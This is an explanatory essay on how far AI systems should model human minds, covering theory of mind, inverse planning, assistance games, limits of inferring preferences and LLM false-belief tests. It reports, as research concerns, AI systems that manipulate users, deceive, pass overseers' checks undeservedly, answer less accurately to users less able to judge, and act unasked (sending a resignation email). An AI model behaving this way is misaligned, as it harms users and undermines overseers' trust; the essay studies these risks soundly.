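# How Much Should Machines Model Human Minds? Understanding People's Needs and Keeping Machines Under Human Control

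## What it means for a machine to model a person's mind

Mental-state modelling means representing what a person believes, wants, intends or feels in order to predict or respond to them. Psychologists call the human ability to do this theory of mind. Designers of AI systems have reason to want a similar ability in their machines because users seldom spell out what they need. Many researchers also think that a machine could not act on human values without modelling the people who hold them. But a system that can work out what its users and overseers think is also better able to steer them, pass their checks without deserving to, or overrule them. How much a machine should model human minds is therefore a question in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave in accordance with human values.

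*LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment* (Street, 2024) gives the example of a user who types "Help me file my tax return" to an assistant built on a large language model (LLM), a program that learns from large amounts of text how to answer in ordinary language. The user may want to find a tax adviser, complete the return herself, or learn how filing works. Suppose three different machines receive her request.

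A literal machine responds to these words by opening the tax authority's form, whoever is asking. A goal-inferring machine looks for evidence of what the user wants. If she has just asked what counts as a business expense, it explains; if she has pasted in her income, it starts on the form; and if it has no evidence, it asks her. A machine with a full profile has two years of notes on her. According to these notes, she went freelance last spring, wrongly believes the deadline is a month later than it is, finds forms frightening, and tends to accept the first option she is offered when she is frightened. This machine can correct her about the deadline before she asks and have half the return ready. The same notes would also be useful to someone selling overpriced tax advice.

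A machine that guesses at a user's goals can make errors that a machine following literal instructions cannot. Street imagines one assistant that mistakes a user's frustration with her boss for a wish to resign and sends the resignation email, and another that mistakes a longing for an expensive car for an order to buy one. Even a correct guess does not settle what the machine should do, since a user may want to hurt somebody.

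### Degrees of modelling

The term theory of mind comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), in *Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?* They define an individual as having one if he "imputes mental states to himself and others". They called it a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly, and because inferring them makes it possible to predict what others will do. The definition doesn't require the theory to be complete or correct. Philosophers dispute whether a machine can impute mental states in the full sense. Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, avoids the dispute by using Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which lets us speak of a system's beliefs and goals to the extent that doing so usefully describes its behaviour.

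Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee, watched thirty-second videotapes of a man in a cage trying to get bananas that hung too high, lay outside the bars, or lay beyond a box that blocked his reach. She then chose between two photographs, only one of which showed a solution. She chose the solution on 21 of 24 trials, and all three errors came on the one problem that required lifting cement blocks off the box first. Premack and Woodruff thought that she understood what the man wanted. They conceded that this experiment alone could not rule out that she had seen people and objects in similar sequences before and simply picked the picture that completed the sequence. *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* still raises this doubt, noting that the experiment tested a single, language-trained ape, who might have relied on an association between doors and keys.

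At a minimum, a machine can predict people's behaviour from past behaviour, which is all that the duller explanation credits Sarah with doing. A shop's website does this when it lists what similar customers bought, without representing anybody's mind. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, argues that a theory of mind should explain behaviour as well as predict it. Software that recognises patterns in how people move can forecast where a person will go next, but it cannot explain why. Cuzzolin also expects a theory of mind to cope better with rare situations, where past behaviour offers little guidance. He admits, however, that if a machine also builds its theory from observations, it is not obvious how the theory makes up for missing ones.

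When a machine infers a person's goals, it adds a hidden cause to its model of their behavior. If a user opens a tax form, closes it and searches for "accountant near me", the goal of getting their taxes filed explains all three actions.

Inferring beliefs is harder, because beliefs can be false. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* describes the usual test, the Sally-Anne task. A child watches a doll called Sally put a marble in her basket and leave. While Sally is away, a second doll, Anne, moves the marble to her own box. The experimenter then asks the child where Sally will think the marble is. A child who knows only Sally's goal and the facts will point to the box. To answer "the basket", the child has to distinguish what Sally believes from what is true. The same problem arises with the freelancer's deadline. A machine that knew only the real deadline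 and that she wanted to file on time would expect her to have started by now.

Studies of apes suggest that a mind could have one of these abilities without the other. Call and Tomasello (2008) found solid evidence that chimpanzees understand what others want, see and know, but no evidence at that time that they understand false beliefs. However, *Apes perform like infants in false-belief tasks* (Bugnyar, 2017) describes a later experiment by Krupenye and colleagues in which great apes passed a version of the false-belief test that measures where they look in anticipation.

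Beliefs can also be about other beliefs, and the order of a belief is the depth of this nesting. "She thinks the deadline is in February" is first order. "She thinks that the assistant thinks she has already registered" is second order, and it would explain why she never mentioned registration. Street instead counts "orders of intentionality", which include the thinker's own state and so run one higher. "I think you believe that she knows" has three. Evidence Street cites suggests that most people can manage five orders of intentionality, or four orders of belief, and Premack and Woodruff had already remarked that about four steps make human beings uncomfortable. Deeper nesting can help in some settings. Street reports a negotiation game in which de Weerd and colleagues found that artificial agents scored higher with each added order of intentionality, up to the fifth. Gurney, Hughes, Pynadath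 and colleagues (2025), in *Theory of mind in robots and intelligent systems*, mention less adversarial uses, such as coordinating work in warehouses and hospitals. Street warns that an agent that went past the human limit might reason in ways that people could not follow.

Keeping a lasting profile of one person extends the modelling over time but need not make it deeper. *ToM4AI 2026*, a volume of workshop papers (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026), includes an account by Kim, Islam and Goel of SAMI, a system that keeps such profiles. SAMI has served more than 11,000 users over ten semesters in Georgia Tech's online master's programme in computer science. It reads the posts in which students introduce themselves, stores their hobbies, locations and academic interests, and suggests classmates they might like to meet. In one example, a student writes of working in Atlanta and having been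 born in Seoul, and SAMI records Seoul as the student's current location. A profile like this contains hardly anything about beliefs, whereas a chatbot might track a user's false belief carefully through one conversation and keep no record of it afterwards.

Researchers disagree about whether knowledge of a person's lasting character belongs to theory of mind. *At the heart of human communication* (2025) gives the understanding of enduring traits and personal histories a separate name, "folk psychology". The psychologist Geoff Bird told the workshop that recognising a person's traits across different contexts is the core of theory of mind. The practical difficulty for machines is that their profiles of people become outdated. Cuzzolin makes continual updating his first principle for a machine theory of mind, and Street observes that thoughts and feelings pass, so a system that aligns itself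 with a user's present state may soon be misaligned again.

### Knowing a feeling and caring about it

Street distinguishes cognitive empathy, the ability to understand how another person feels, from affective empathy, the ability to feel it too. Neither is the same as wanting the person to be well. For example, a skilled con artist understands exactly how lonely a widow is and uses that to deceive her, while a friend may share someone's panic without being any help.

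Premack and Woodruff came across the distinction between understanding someone's goal and wanting them to achieve it by chance, in a follow-up experiment. The man in the original banana tapes was Keith, Sarah's favourite trainer. They filmed the same four problems with another actor, whom they called Bill and for whom she showed no affection, then showed her both sets of tapes. The wrong photographs now mostly showed mishaps, such as the actor falling over the box or lying on the floor under the cement blocks. Sarah chose the good outcome on all eight trials for Keith but on only two of eight for Bill. After the experimenters had allowed for her liking some pictures more than others, she still chose a bad outcome for Bill on ten of twelve trials, and nine of those ten fitted the problem he was facing. If she understood what Bill was trying to do, she still did not choose for him to succeed,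 though Premack and Woodruff note that choosing a picture of an accident is not the same as causing one. The experiment involved one animal and few trials, but research on children points the same way. According to studies that Street cites, the ringleaders among school bullies have better theory of mind than their followers, their victims or the children who defend the victims.

Ward goes further, arguing that to care about someone's preferences for their own sake, and not merely as facts to work around, an agent needs preferences about preferences. It must want the other person to get what they want. Caring therefore requires more than an accurate model of a person. An agent capable of such preferences can also want the person not to get what they want, which is spite.

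How a machine responds to a person's distress depends on the objective it pursues, so its skill at recognising distress is no evidence of what it will do. A sympathetic tone is also poor evidence. Street expects such a tone to make users feel safe, and users who feel safe may disclose more than is wise or come to depend on the system.

### What researchers hope for and what they fear

Street describes opportunities and risks for single users and then for groups. An assistant might explain things to a user at the right level, leaving out what she already knows, and one that understood feelings might do better in teaching, elderly care or psychological support. In a group, an assistant might tell one co-writer that a comment will sound harsher to the others than he intends. It might also assign blame more as people do, by considering what someone knew and intended.

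However, a system that models its users may answer the same question differently for two people, and the one who needs more help may get the worse answer. Street cites evidence that LLMs answer less accurately when the user appears less able to evaluate the answer. A system that can predict what will please a user may also satisfy a passing mood at the expense of the user's longer-term goals. Street's example is a voter who wants to choose the best candidate for her community but prefers answers that don't challenge her political biases. And if only some people can afford an assistant that models the other party in a negotiation, the rest will get worse deals.

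In Street's account, inaccurate modelling brings only risks, while accurate modelling brings both opportunities and risks. Greater accuracy therefore reduces the risks that come from misreading people but increases the dangers of manipulation and deception. Much of this argument rests on analogy with human psychology, and Street calls for research on whether LLMs already adapt their answers to what they infer about a user's state of mind.

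Ward similarly argues that theory of mind is, "in a sense", "dual-use". It helps a machine understand, predict and satisfy human goals, but it is also required for manipulation and deception. Ward adds that nobody seriously doubted that advanced AI systems would understand human values. If that is right, the dispute is over whether more understanding produces better conduct. His evidence that it might is thin. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, had better theory of mind than its predecessors, and human raters judged its behaviour more aligned, but it also differed from them in many other ways.

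In their editors' note, Alon and colleagues ask how closely theory of mind in AI resembles the human kind, and whether a resemblance is desirable. They see a case for it because, although the way people infer what others think is full of biases, the editors think some of these biases are useful for fostering trust and saving effort in predicting what others will do. Yet they suggest that human-like social intelligence should perhaps not be the engineering goal, since people might be less tempted to treat a machine without it as human and might be spared some harms.

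Elmadagli and Renoux (2026), in *Theory of Whose Mind?*, want social robotics to drop the concept of theory of mind altogether because of its history. Psychologists developed the concept largely by studying autistic children, whom they believed to lack theory of mind, and then treated those children's failures on the tests as proof that it existed. Elmadagli and Renoux call this reasoning circular. They add that parents and teachers do not rate autistic people who improve on false-belief tasks as better adjusted socially. They also point out that non-autistic people misread autistic people too, which the autistic scholar Milton named the "double-empathy problem". Elmadagli and Renoux argue that giving a robot an artificial theory of mind would build in one group's way of being social as the norm.

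This objection is to the label and the norm more than to the modelling. Elmadagli and Renoux accept that robots need to handle false beliefs and take other perspectives to work with people, and they want research on those skills to continue under the skills' own names. Cuzzolin makes a related complaint, that researchers have been "shooting in the dark" without a formal definition, and proposes one. Neither change would resolve the concern about norms. A machine that has learned from the majority how worry looks and sounds will misread people who show it differently, and it may do so with confidence.

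### Why "how much" is several questions

Machines can differ in both what they model about a person and how detailed the model is, so the dispute isn't about a single quantity that runs from the literal machine to the full profile. In the tax example, one machine might represent only the user's goal, another her mistaken belief about the deadline as well, and another her habit of giving way under pressure. Each item can also be rough or detailed. For example, "probably self-employed" is much less detailed than a dated record of every invoice.

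Models of human minds also differ in whom they describe. Developers commonly train LLMs by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate an LLM's answers and training pushes it towards the ones they prefer. Street notes that this generalises from thousands of people, whereas what an LLM infers during a conversation concerns the person who is present. A machine may also model people who are not its users, such as the engineers who test it, and that raises different problems from knowing a customer's taste.

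The machine's objective can matter more than any of these. A tutoring program might build a detailed picture of what a pupil misunderstands, use it to choose the next explanation, and delete it when the lesson ends. A sales program might store only which kind of warning makes each visitor buy. Most people would rather deal with the tutoring program, even though it models far more of the person.

Systems also differ in how easily people can inspect the models made of them. SAMI's users often asked for corrections to its stored information, and Kim, Islam and Goel have designed a version that finds the source of a mistake, changes the entry and tells the user step by step what it changed. Street describes the opposite case, an assistant that settles a dispute within a group based on feelings it has inferred but nobody has stated or written down. Members of the group would struggle to judge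 whether it had treated them fairly. The problem may grow if systems begin to infer mental states unasked. Gurney and colleagues say that current approaches mostly infer them when instructed to, and regard doing so spontaneously as the next step.

Limiting one of these dimensions can leave the others unchanged. A rule against lasting profiles would prevent a system from keeping two years of notes about the freelancer, but the system could still notice in the first minute that she is frightened and offer her the expensive adviser. Some researchers propose keeping human models out of certain systems entirely. This would address all the dimensions at once, but such a system could not tell her that she has the deadline wrong.

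## How a machine infers what a person wants

People tend to do things that serve their goals, so what a person does is evidence of what she wants. The usual way to turn that evidence into an estimate is inverse planning, which starts from what she did and works back to the goals and beliefs that would explain it. This reverses ordinary planning, which starts from a goal and works out what to do.

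### From an action to a goal

The designer begins by listing candidate goals and giving each a probability. Suppose the freelancer who asked for help with her tax return has just opened the blank form instead of the list of advisers next to it. Goal A is to complete the return herself, and goal B is to have an adviser do it. With no other information, the machine starts by giving each goal a probability of one half.

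The machine also needs a rule for how people act on their goals. The usual one is:

P(action | goal) ∝ exp(β × value of the action under the goal)

The left-hand side is the probability that a person with this goal would choose this action. To find it, the machine computes the exponential for every action open to her, then divides each result by the total so that the probabilities add up to one. Better actions are more likely but never certain. The number β measures how reliably she picks the better action. If β is zero, she chooses at random, and as β grows, she gets closer to always choosing the best action. Researchers call someone who follows this rule Boltzmann-rational, or noisily rational. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, count this rule among the three models of behaviour that researchers use most.

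Suppose that opening the form is worth 1 more to her than looking for an adviser under goal A, and 1 less under goal B. If β is 1, a person with goal A opens the form with probability 0.73 and a person with goal B does so with probability 0.27. Bayes' rule multiplies each goal's starting probability by the probability of the action under that goal, then rescales the results to add up to one. The two goals started equally likely, so after she opens the form, the probability of goal A is 0.73. If β is 3, the same calculation gives 0.95. The machine draws a more confident conclusion from the same click only because its designer assumed that she is more rational. With a β of 1, it would take three such clicks to reach 0.95.

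Beliefs enter the calculation in the same way. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. Ben may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think the can contains tuna. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum's method therefore weighs combinations of goals and beliefs, using what the machine already knows about both. If the machine knows that Ben hates anchovies, a mistake becomes the more likely explanation.

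### Why not just copy people?

Inverse reinforcement learning applies the same reasoning to long series of choices. It looks for a reward function that would make the observed behaviour the best available, or close to it. A reward function is a rule that scores situations and actions by how much the person wants them. Imitation learning copies what people did in each situation without inferring a reward function, which has the advantage of not requiring the assumption that they acted sensibly.

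Copying people's past behaviour is less useful when circumstances change. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares inverse reinforcement learning with a branch of economics that independently developed much the same mathematics. Its example from economics is the Danish car market. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, with little variation over time, so past purchases cannot show directly what Danes would buy if the tax were low. Gillingham and colleagues estimated what car buyers wanted, then computed what they would choose under other tax rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher tax on petrol would leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions.

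The largest published real-world use of inverse reinforcement learning that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. Its developers used data from 110 million trips and a model with 360 million adjustable numbers to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Recommendations based on the model improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

Travellers reveal their tastes in routes every day, but many other preferences never show in behaviour. De Font-Reaulx points out that he has never had the chance to run away from a scorpion in his bedroom, yet anybody could guess that he would rather not have one there. He thinks people make such guesses by working out what one value implies about another. If Miriam gets a flu jab, a machine would do better to conclude that she wants to avoid flu and thinks the jab will help than that she finds vaccination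 rewarding.

In his formula, the value of an outcome is what it is worth for its own sake plus the difference it makes to other things the person cares about. Suppose Miriam regards flu as a loss of 100 points and thinks the jab cuts her risk from 20 to 5 per cent. The jab is worth 15 points to her, and it would be worth nothing if she thought it made no difference. A machine that represented her reasons could also predict that she would avoid a coughing colleague. The proposal draws on neuroscience and everyday examples, and it still needs to be tested in a working system.

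### The assistance game

A machine that learned a person's reward function perfectly could still misuse it by adopting it as its own. A robot that watched people in the morning might learn that they want coffee, but *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out that the robot should aim to help them get what they want, rather than want coffee itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also object that inverse reinforcement learning treats the person as if she were acting alone. Someone making coffee efficiently does not stop to show a watching robot where the spare supplies are, and the robot has no chance to ask what a button does.

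They modelled the human and the robot as two players in a game, rather than as the watched and the watcher. Both act, each sees what the other does, and both receive the same reward. The reward depends on θ, a quantity describing what the human wants. Only the human knows θ, but both players know how likely each value of it was at the start. The robot always tries to maximise the human's reward, and it gets better at this as it learns about θ. *AssistanceZero* (2025) traces these assistance games both to this paper and to earlier work by Fern and colleagues on "hidden-goal" problems. Fern and colleagues treated the human as part of the robot's surroundings, whereas making her a player gives her a reason to teach the robot what she wants.

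In their worked example, a person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. She goes first and makes two items in any combination. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she considers only her own turn, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot infers that she prefers staples and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.02 on her own turn, but the robot infers that she likes both about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Her best policy is to make one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55. A machine that assumed she was considering only her own turn would expect her to make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5.

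Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also compared the two kinds of demonstration in a navigation task, using simulated humans with 500 different sets of preferences. Robots later lost less reward through misunderstanding after watching an instructive demonstration than after watching an efficient one. They lost least when they assumed the human was moderately rational. A robot learns nothing from a demonstration if it assumes the human acts at random. Assuming perfection also limits what it can learn, because many different preferences can have the same perfect route, and the robot can no longer use small departures from that route to tell them apart.

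The game is hard to solve. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the robot can play optimally using only the current state and its probabilities for θ, without remembering everything that has happened. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) reports that planning over all the ways those probabilities might change is still too slow to do while the robot is working. It gives an exact solution for problems where a single step can resolve the robot's uncertainty. The small scale of many earlier studies reflects this difficulty. *AssistanceZero* describes games on small grids, with around ten or fewer possible reward settings and tasks such as collecting lemons or gemstones.

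*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies a human and an assistant who interact repeatedly and both learn from experience. Its algorithms run efficiently, and their guarantee is measured against a benchmark of about 63 per cent of the optimum. Over T rounds, the pair's average shortfall from that benchmark shrinks in proportion to 1/T^¼, or to 1/√T if the two agree beforehand on a code that links the human's actions to what the assistant should do. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the shortfall after ten thousand rounds is a tenth without the code and a hundredth with it.

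The optimal pair of strategies in the original game also assumes that the human and robot have coordinated perfectly beforehand, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede is infeasible in practice. A real robot has to guess whether the person is teaching it. The robot's uncertainty about what the person wants is also useful in the off-switch game, a related model of when a machine would let a person turn it off.

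### When to act on a guess and when to ask

After estimating how probable each possible goal is, the machine must still decide whether any of them is probable enough to act on. In 1998 and 1999, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research studied software that infers its users' needs. He treated this decision as a comparison of expected values, in which the software should act on its guess only when doing so is better on average than asking the user or leaving them alone.

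Suppose a right guess is worth 10 to the freelancer, a wrong guess is worth −15, and asking first is worth 9, because she gets what she wants after a small interruption. If the machine is right with probability p, acting without asking is worth 10p − 15(1 − p) on average, which exceeds 9 only when p is above 0.96. The machine that assumed a β of 3 and reached 0.95 should therefore ask. If a wrong guess is worth −2 instead, perhaps because the machine has prepared a draft she can throw away, the threshold falls to about 0.92 and the same machine should act without asking. The machine that assumed a β of 1 should ask in both cases.

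Making mistakes much less harmful lowered the threshold by only four percentage points because asking bothered her so little. If she is driving and a question is worth only 5, the machine should act above 80 per cent when a wrong guess is worth −15, and above 58 per cent when it is worth −2. An assistant with one fixed confidence threshold would interrupt some people far too often and act too freely for others.

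The threshold protects her only if the machine's confidence is justified. Suppose she wants an adviser but keeps opening the form because the website puts it at the top of every page. With a β of 1, each opening multiplies the odds in favour of goal A by about 2.7. After five openings, the machine assigns a probability of 99.3 per cent to her wanting to complete the return herself, and it stops asking. The rule treats her errors as independent, which would make them tend to cancel out, but they all have the same cause.

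### Why watching longer may not help

A machine cannot separate a person's goals from her habits using her behaviour alone, however long it watches her. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They call whatever turns her wants into actions her planner, which includes all her biases and mistakes. They assume the machine knows what she would do in every situation, which is more than any real machine could know. The machine has to find a planner and a reward function that together produce that behaviour.

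Far too many pairs of wants and planner fit her behaviour. Perhaps she wants to do what she does at each moment and is perfectly rational. She might instead want nothing and have a planner that produces the same behaviour whatever she wants. Or she might hate everything she does and have a planner that reliably picks the worst option. These three accounts fit every observation as well as a sensible one in which she wants an adviser and the layout of a web page misleads her.

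Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the problem with Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and holds a very strong hand. Only four tens would beat it, and Bob has been betting as if he had them, but she calls. If Alice wants money, she has trusted the odds and expects to win. If she wants to seduce Bob by letting him win a large pot, she has trusted his confident manner and expects to lose. The two goals are opposites, yet either one can explain her call when combined with a suitable belief about Bob's hand.

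Scientists usually prefer the simplest theory that fits the data, but Armstrong and Mindermann's more surprising result is that this rule does not favour sensible accounts of what a person wants. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would describe the planner and the reward function. The absurd accounts are about as simple as any account can be, since each needs little more than a description of the behaviour itself. A sensible account must also contain a great deal of detail about which actions were mistakes and how serious they were. For example, irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for goods, and a full account would have to explain why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Any sensible account also has a reversed version, with the opposite wants and a planner that works against them, and the program for it is hardly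 any longer.

The absurd accounts are provably simple, provided that the programming language is a reasonable one. Armstrong and Mindermann have not proved that a sensible account must be more complicated, but they support this conjecture with evidence about how intricate human biases are and how long people have failed to find a simple theory of rationality. If they are right, the possible harm is large, because whatever the machine decides to do, some reward function that fits the evidence makes that decision at least half as bad as the worst possible one.

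Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people often agree about each other's wants and mistakes because they share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions and argue that nobody could learn them from observation alone, so people's agreement doesn't show that observation is enough to solve the problem. The success of Google Maps fits this argument. Its developers could learn what travellers wanted because the method assumed from the start that travellers choose their routes fairly well.

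### How accurate must the assumptions be?

No machine will have a perfect model of human behaviour, so it matters how quickly errors in the model lead to errors about what people want. Some modelling errors are serious. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a simulated person who looks only a few steps ahead, so she walks towards a modest reward nearby without seeing a larger one further off. A machine that assumes she is Boltzmann-rational concludes that the distant reward cannot be much better. In tests of this kind, assuming the wrong type of irrationality harmed the machine's inferences far more than the irrationality itself did.

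Mistakes about which options a person had can be even worse. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys a product in a flashy package because she can't judge the cheaper one on its merits. A machine that treats her choice as a fair comparison of the two will learn that she values flashy packaging. In the extreme case, the machine's list of her options is so wrong that her true preference looks like the worst explanation of her choice, and the machine learns the opposite.

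The theoretical results are mixed. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, first proved a pessimistic result for cases where a person's actions can vary continuously, as when steering. They show that for any set of demonstrations, there could be a person who differs from the machine's model by an arbitrarily small amount but whose preferences the machine gets badly wrong. Their proof constructs such a person by altering her behaviour at exactly the actions the machine happened to observe, which they consider unlikely to occur in practice.

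They then looked for conditions that exclude such cases. The main one is that behaviour responds smoothly to preferences. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla should not switch to vanilla because chocolate has become even better. Under this condition, the expected squared error in the inferred preferences is at most 2/c times the average error in the human model, measured by a standard distance between probability distributions. The constant c is larger when a person's behaviour distinguishes more sharply between similar preferences. In grid worlds and a lunar-landing game, with simulated biases and with demonstrations from real people, small errors in the model did not produce large errors in the inferred reward.

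Skalse and Abate dispute that this is reassuring. Hong and colleagues measure the distance between two reward functions by the difference in the rewards they assign. Suppose one function gives tea 0.01 more than coffee and another gives coffee 0.01 more than tea. The two are almost identical by that measure, but a machine that acts on the wrong one brings the wrong drink every time. Skalse and Abate instead use a measure that is zero only when two reward functions rank every possible way of behaving in the same order. Their other objections are that Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward function, which rarely exists, and leave open how often the smoothness condition holds. Hong and colleagues themselves give a simple navigation problem in which it fails.

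Skalse and Abate note that a machine using the Boltzmann rule recovers the person's ranking when its model of behaviour is exactly right. But their analysis suggests that very mild errors in the model can cause very large errors in what the machine infers. Their standard is strict because it requires a guarantee for every reward function the person might have, whereas the favourable result of Hong and colleagues concerns the average case. A film recommender could reasonably rely on the average, but rare large errors matter more for a machine that acts on its own in high-stakes settings, so Skalse and Abate's result deserves more weight there.

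### When a cleverer model of the person does worse

Since people do teach, a machine that assumes they are teaching should learn more from them. Milli and Dragan tested this in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) by comparing two robots. The literal robot assumes that the person is just pursuing her goal, while the pedagogic robot assumes that she chooses her actions to inform a literal robot.

Suppose a robot has to work out whether it may walk on the grass, and both answers are equally likely at first. The pavement is always allowed. If the grass is allowed too, a literal person is equally likely to walk on either, while a teaching person always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. The robot then sees somebody use the pavement. A literal robot, which assumes the person is literal, lowers its probability that grass is allowed from a half to a third. A pedagogic robot, which assumes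 the person is teaching, lowers it to zero, since a teacher would have walked on the grass if it were allowed. If the person was in fact literal, the pedagogic robot has become certain that grass is forbidden after seeing a choice that person would make half the time even if it were allowed.

Milli and Dragan proved that this asymmetry holds in every game where human and robot share a payoff. From best to worst, with ties possible, the pairings are a teaching human with a pedagogic robot, a teaching human with a literal robot, a literal human with a literal robot, and a literal human with a pedagogic robot. The ranking follows because each robot responds as well as possible to the human it expects, so swapping in the other robot cannot improve the result, and because a teaching human does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal human does. A designer who is unsure about the person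 therefore loses less by building the literal robot.

In data from real people, the literal robot did even better than this theory predicts. Milli and Dragan used demonstrations that Ho and colleagues had collected from sixty people, who moved through a grid in which each of three colours of tile might be safe or lose them points. Some played only for themselves. Others knew that a learner would watch and that they would also receive the points the learner earned. The pedagogic robot did significantly worse with people who were not teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. It also did slightly worse than the literal robot with people who were trying to teach, though the difference was not statistically significant.

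Part of the reason is that the pedagogic model was the better description of only 70 per cent of the people the experimenters had asked to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated such a mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points and the literal robot's hardly changed. That drop was too small to explain the whole result, so people must also have differed from the model in ways nobody had identified.

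Milli and Dragan tried to fix this by giving the robot a model that predicts people better, but it made no difference. They also show why a model that predicts better could make things worse. Suppose that people with goal A give demonstration 1 or 2, and people with goal B give 2 or 3. Only demonstration 2 leaves any doubt about the goal. One model might accurately predict how often people with goal B give demonstration 3, yet treat demonstration 2 as equally likely under both goals. Another might predict demonstration 3 less accurately but correctly attribute demonstration 2 mostly to people with goal B. The first model predicts behaviour better overall, but the second is better at inferring what somebody wants. A developer who chooses between human models by how well they predict behaviour may therefore choose the wrong one.

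### What could be done about it

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes how researchers have tried to improve the human model by adding known biases by hand, such as impatience or poor foresight, or by learning the model of behaviour from data. Hong and colleagues cite work showing that a machine that knows what kind of irrationality a person has can sometimes learn more from her than from somebody who makes no mistakes. They also report that Shah and colleagues found it difficult to learn general biases from behaviour across similar tasks without prior knowledge, as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would lead one to expect. Shah and colleagues still had to start from an assumption, for instance that people are close to noisily rational, and then use the data to correct the model.

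Armstrong and Mindermann prefer to state such assumptions openly and find the smallest set that works, but they then have to decide whose assumptions to use. They cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and another study in which people disagreed about the rational choice between gambles and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument. A designer who relies on one group's idea of a mistake will build a machine that "corrects" everybody else. The same worry came up with robots that treat one group's way of being social as the norm.

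Examining how a person makes decisions might reveal what she wants when watching her behavior does not. Suppose an observer could read the procedure Alice follows at the poker table. If the procedure estimated her chances of winning from the cards, she would be playing for money. If it estimated them from Bob's manner and called when she was likely to lose, she would be playing for Bob's benefit. But the observer would need to know which part of the procedure represents the cards and which represents Bob, and nobody has labelled the parts of a human brain that way.

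Designers who cannot avoid error could take the easier course of choosing errors that do less harm. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* found that some mistaken assumptions about people's options cause much less damage than others. Milli and Dragan similarly suggest keeping the robot simple and making it easier for people to teach. Some designers would go further and build assistants that infer no goals.

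Asking the person helps most when the machine is unsure about a plain fact, such as whether the freelancer wants an adviser, and less when it is unsure about her judgement. Her answers are also behaviour, so the machine needs a model of how they relate to what she wants, and they may change depending on how it asks. She may also want something only because she has a fact wrong. De Font-Reaulx imagines a smoker who would quit if he knew what smoking does to his health. A machine could correctly infer both that he wants a cigarette and that he wouldn't want one if he knew the truth, and still be unable to tell from his behaviour which of the two preferences it should serve.

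## How well present AI systems model people, and what users gain

The robots in the assistance games used a rule their designers had supplied to infer people's goals from their actions. LLM developers don't build in such a rule. An LLM learns to predict the next piece of text, then gets further training to make it more useful in conversation, and any ability to model people develops during this training. Researchers therefore have to test for that ability, and they have borrowed many of their tests from child psychology.

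### False-belief stories

In one standard story, a character finds a closed bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". The system has to work out what she thinks is inside. As in the Sally-Anne task, the right answer is her false belief, "chocolate".

*Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) reviews the early results. Strachan and colleagues found in 2024 that GPT-4 matched people on false-belief tasks and outperformed them at understanding irony. But the published stories were probably in GPT-4's training data, so it may have memorized the answers. Kosinski therefore used forty new stories, written by an assistant who did not know the hypothesis, and GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do. On ToMBench, another new set of questions, GPT-4 scored about ten percentage points below people.

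New stories rule out memorised answers, but a system may still have memorised the pattern. In 2023, Ullman altered the story of the mislabelled popcorn bag by making the bag transparent. The character can now see the popcorn, so the label shouldn't fool her, yet GPT-3.5 often failed to adjust its answer. Ullman concluded that LLMs probably had no theory of mind. Pi and colleagues later found that many of these errors disappeared when the story stated that people can see what is inside a transparent bag. In those cases, the model could work out the character's belief but had missed that she could see the popcorn.

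Later models still struggled with stories written to defeat LLMs. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes ExploreToM, a program that searches for stories that models find difficult. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B scored only slightly above chance on its stories. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) gives a more favourable picture of reasoning models, which developers train to write out intermediate steps before answering. These models got altered stories completely wrong under only two of the modifications. In one of those stories, a model called the problem a "classic false belief task" and wrongly concluded that a character called Adu would be mistaken about where a flower was. The paper attributes this failure to the difficulty of picturing the scene, but acknowledges that a reader might suspect the model had followed a memorised pattern.

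### Nested beliefs, and whether thinking longer helps

The Hi-ToM test measures how many layers of belief a system can follow. In one story, five people enter a room where a pumpkin is in a red container, and Ethan moves it to a red treasure chest. Some characters in these stories also deceive the others. The easiest question is where the pumpkin really is. A fourth-order question has the form "Where does Owen think Emma thinks Jayden thinks Olivia thinks the pumpkin is?", which is about as much nesting as most people can manage. The system chooses from fifteen possible places.

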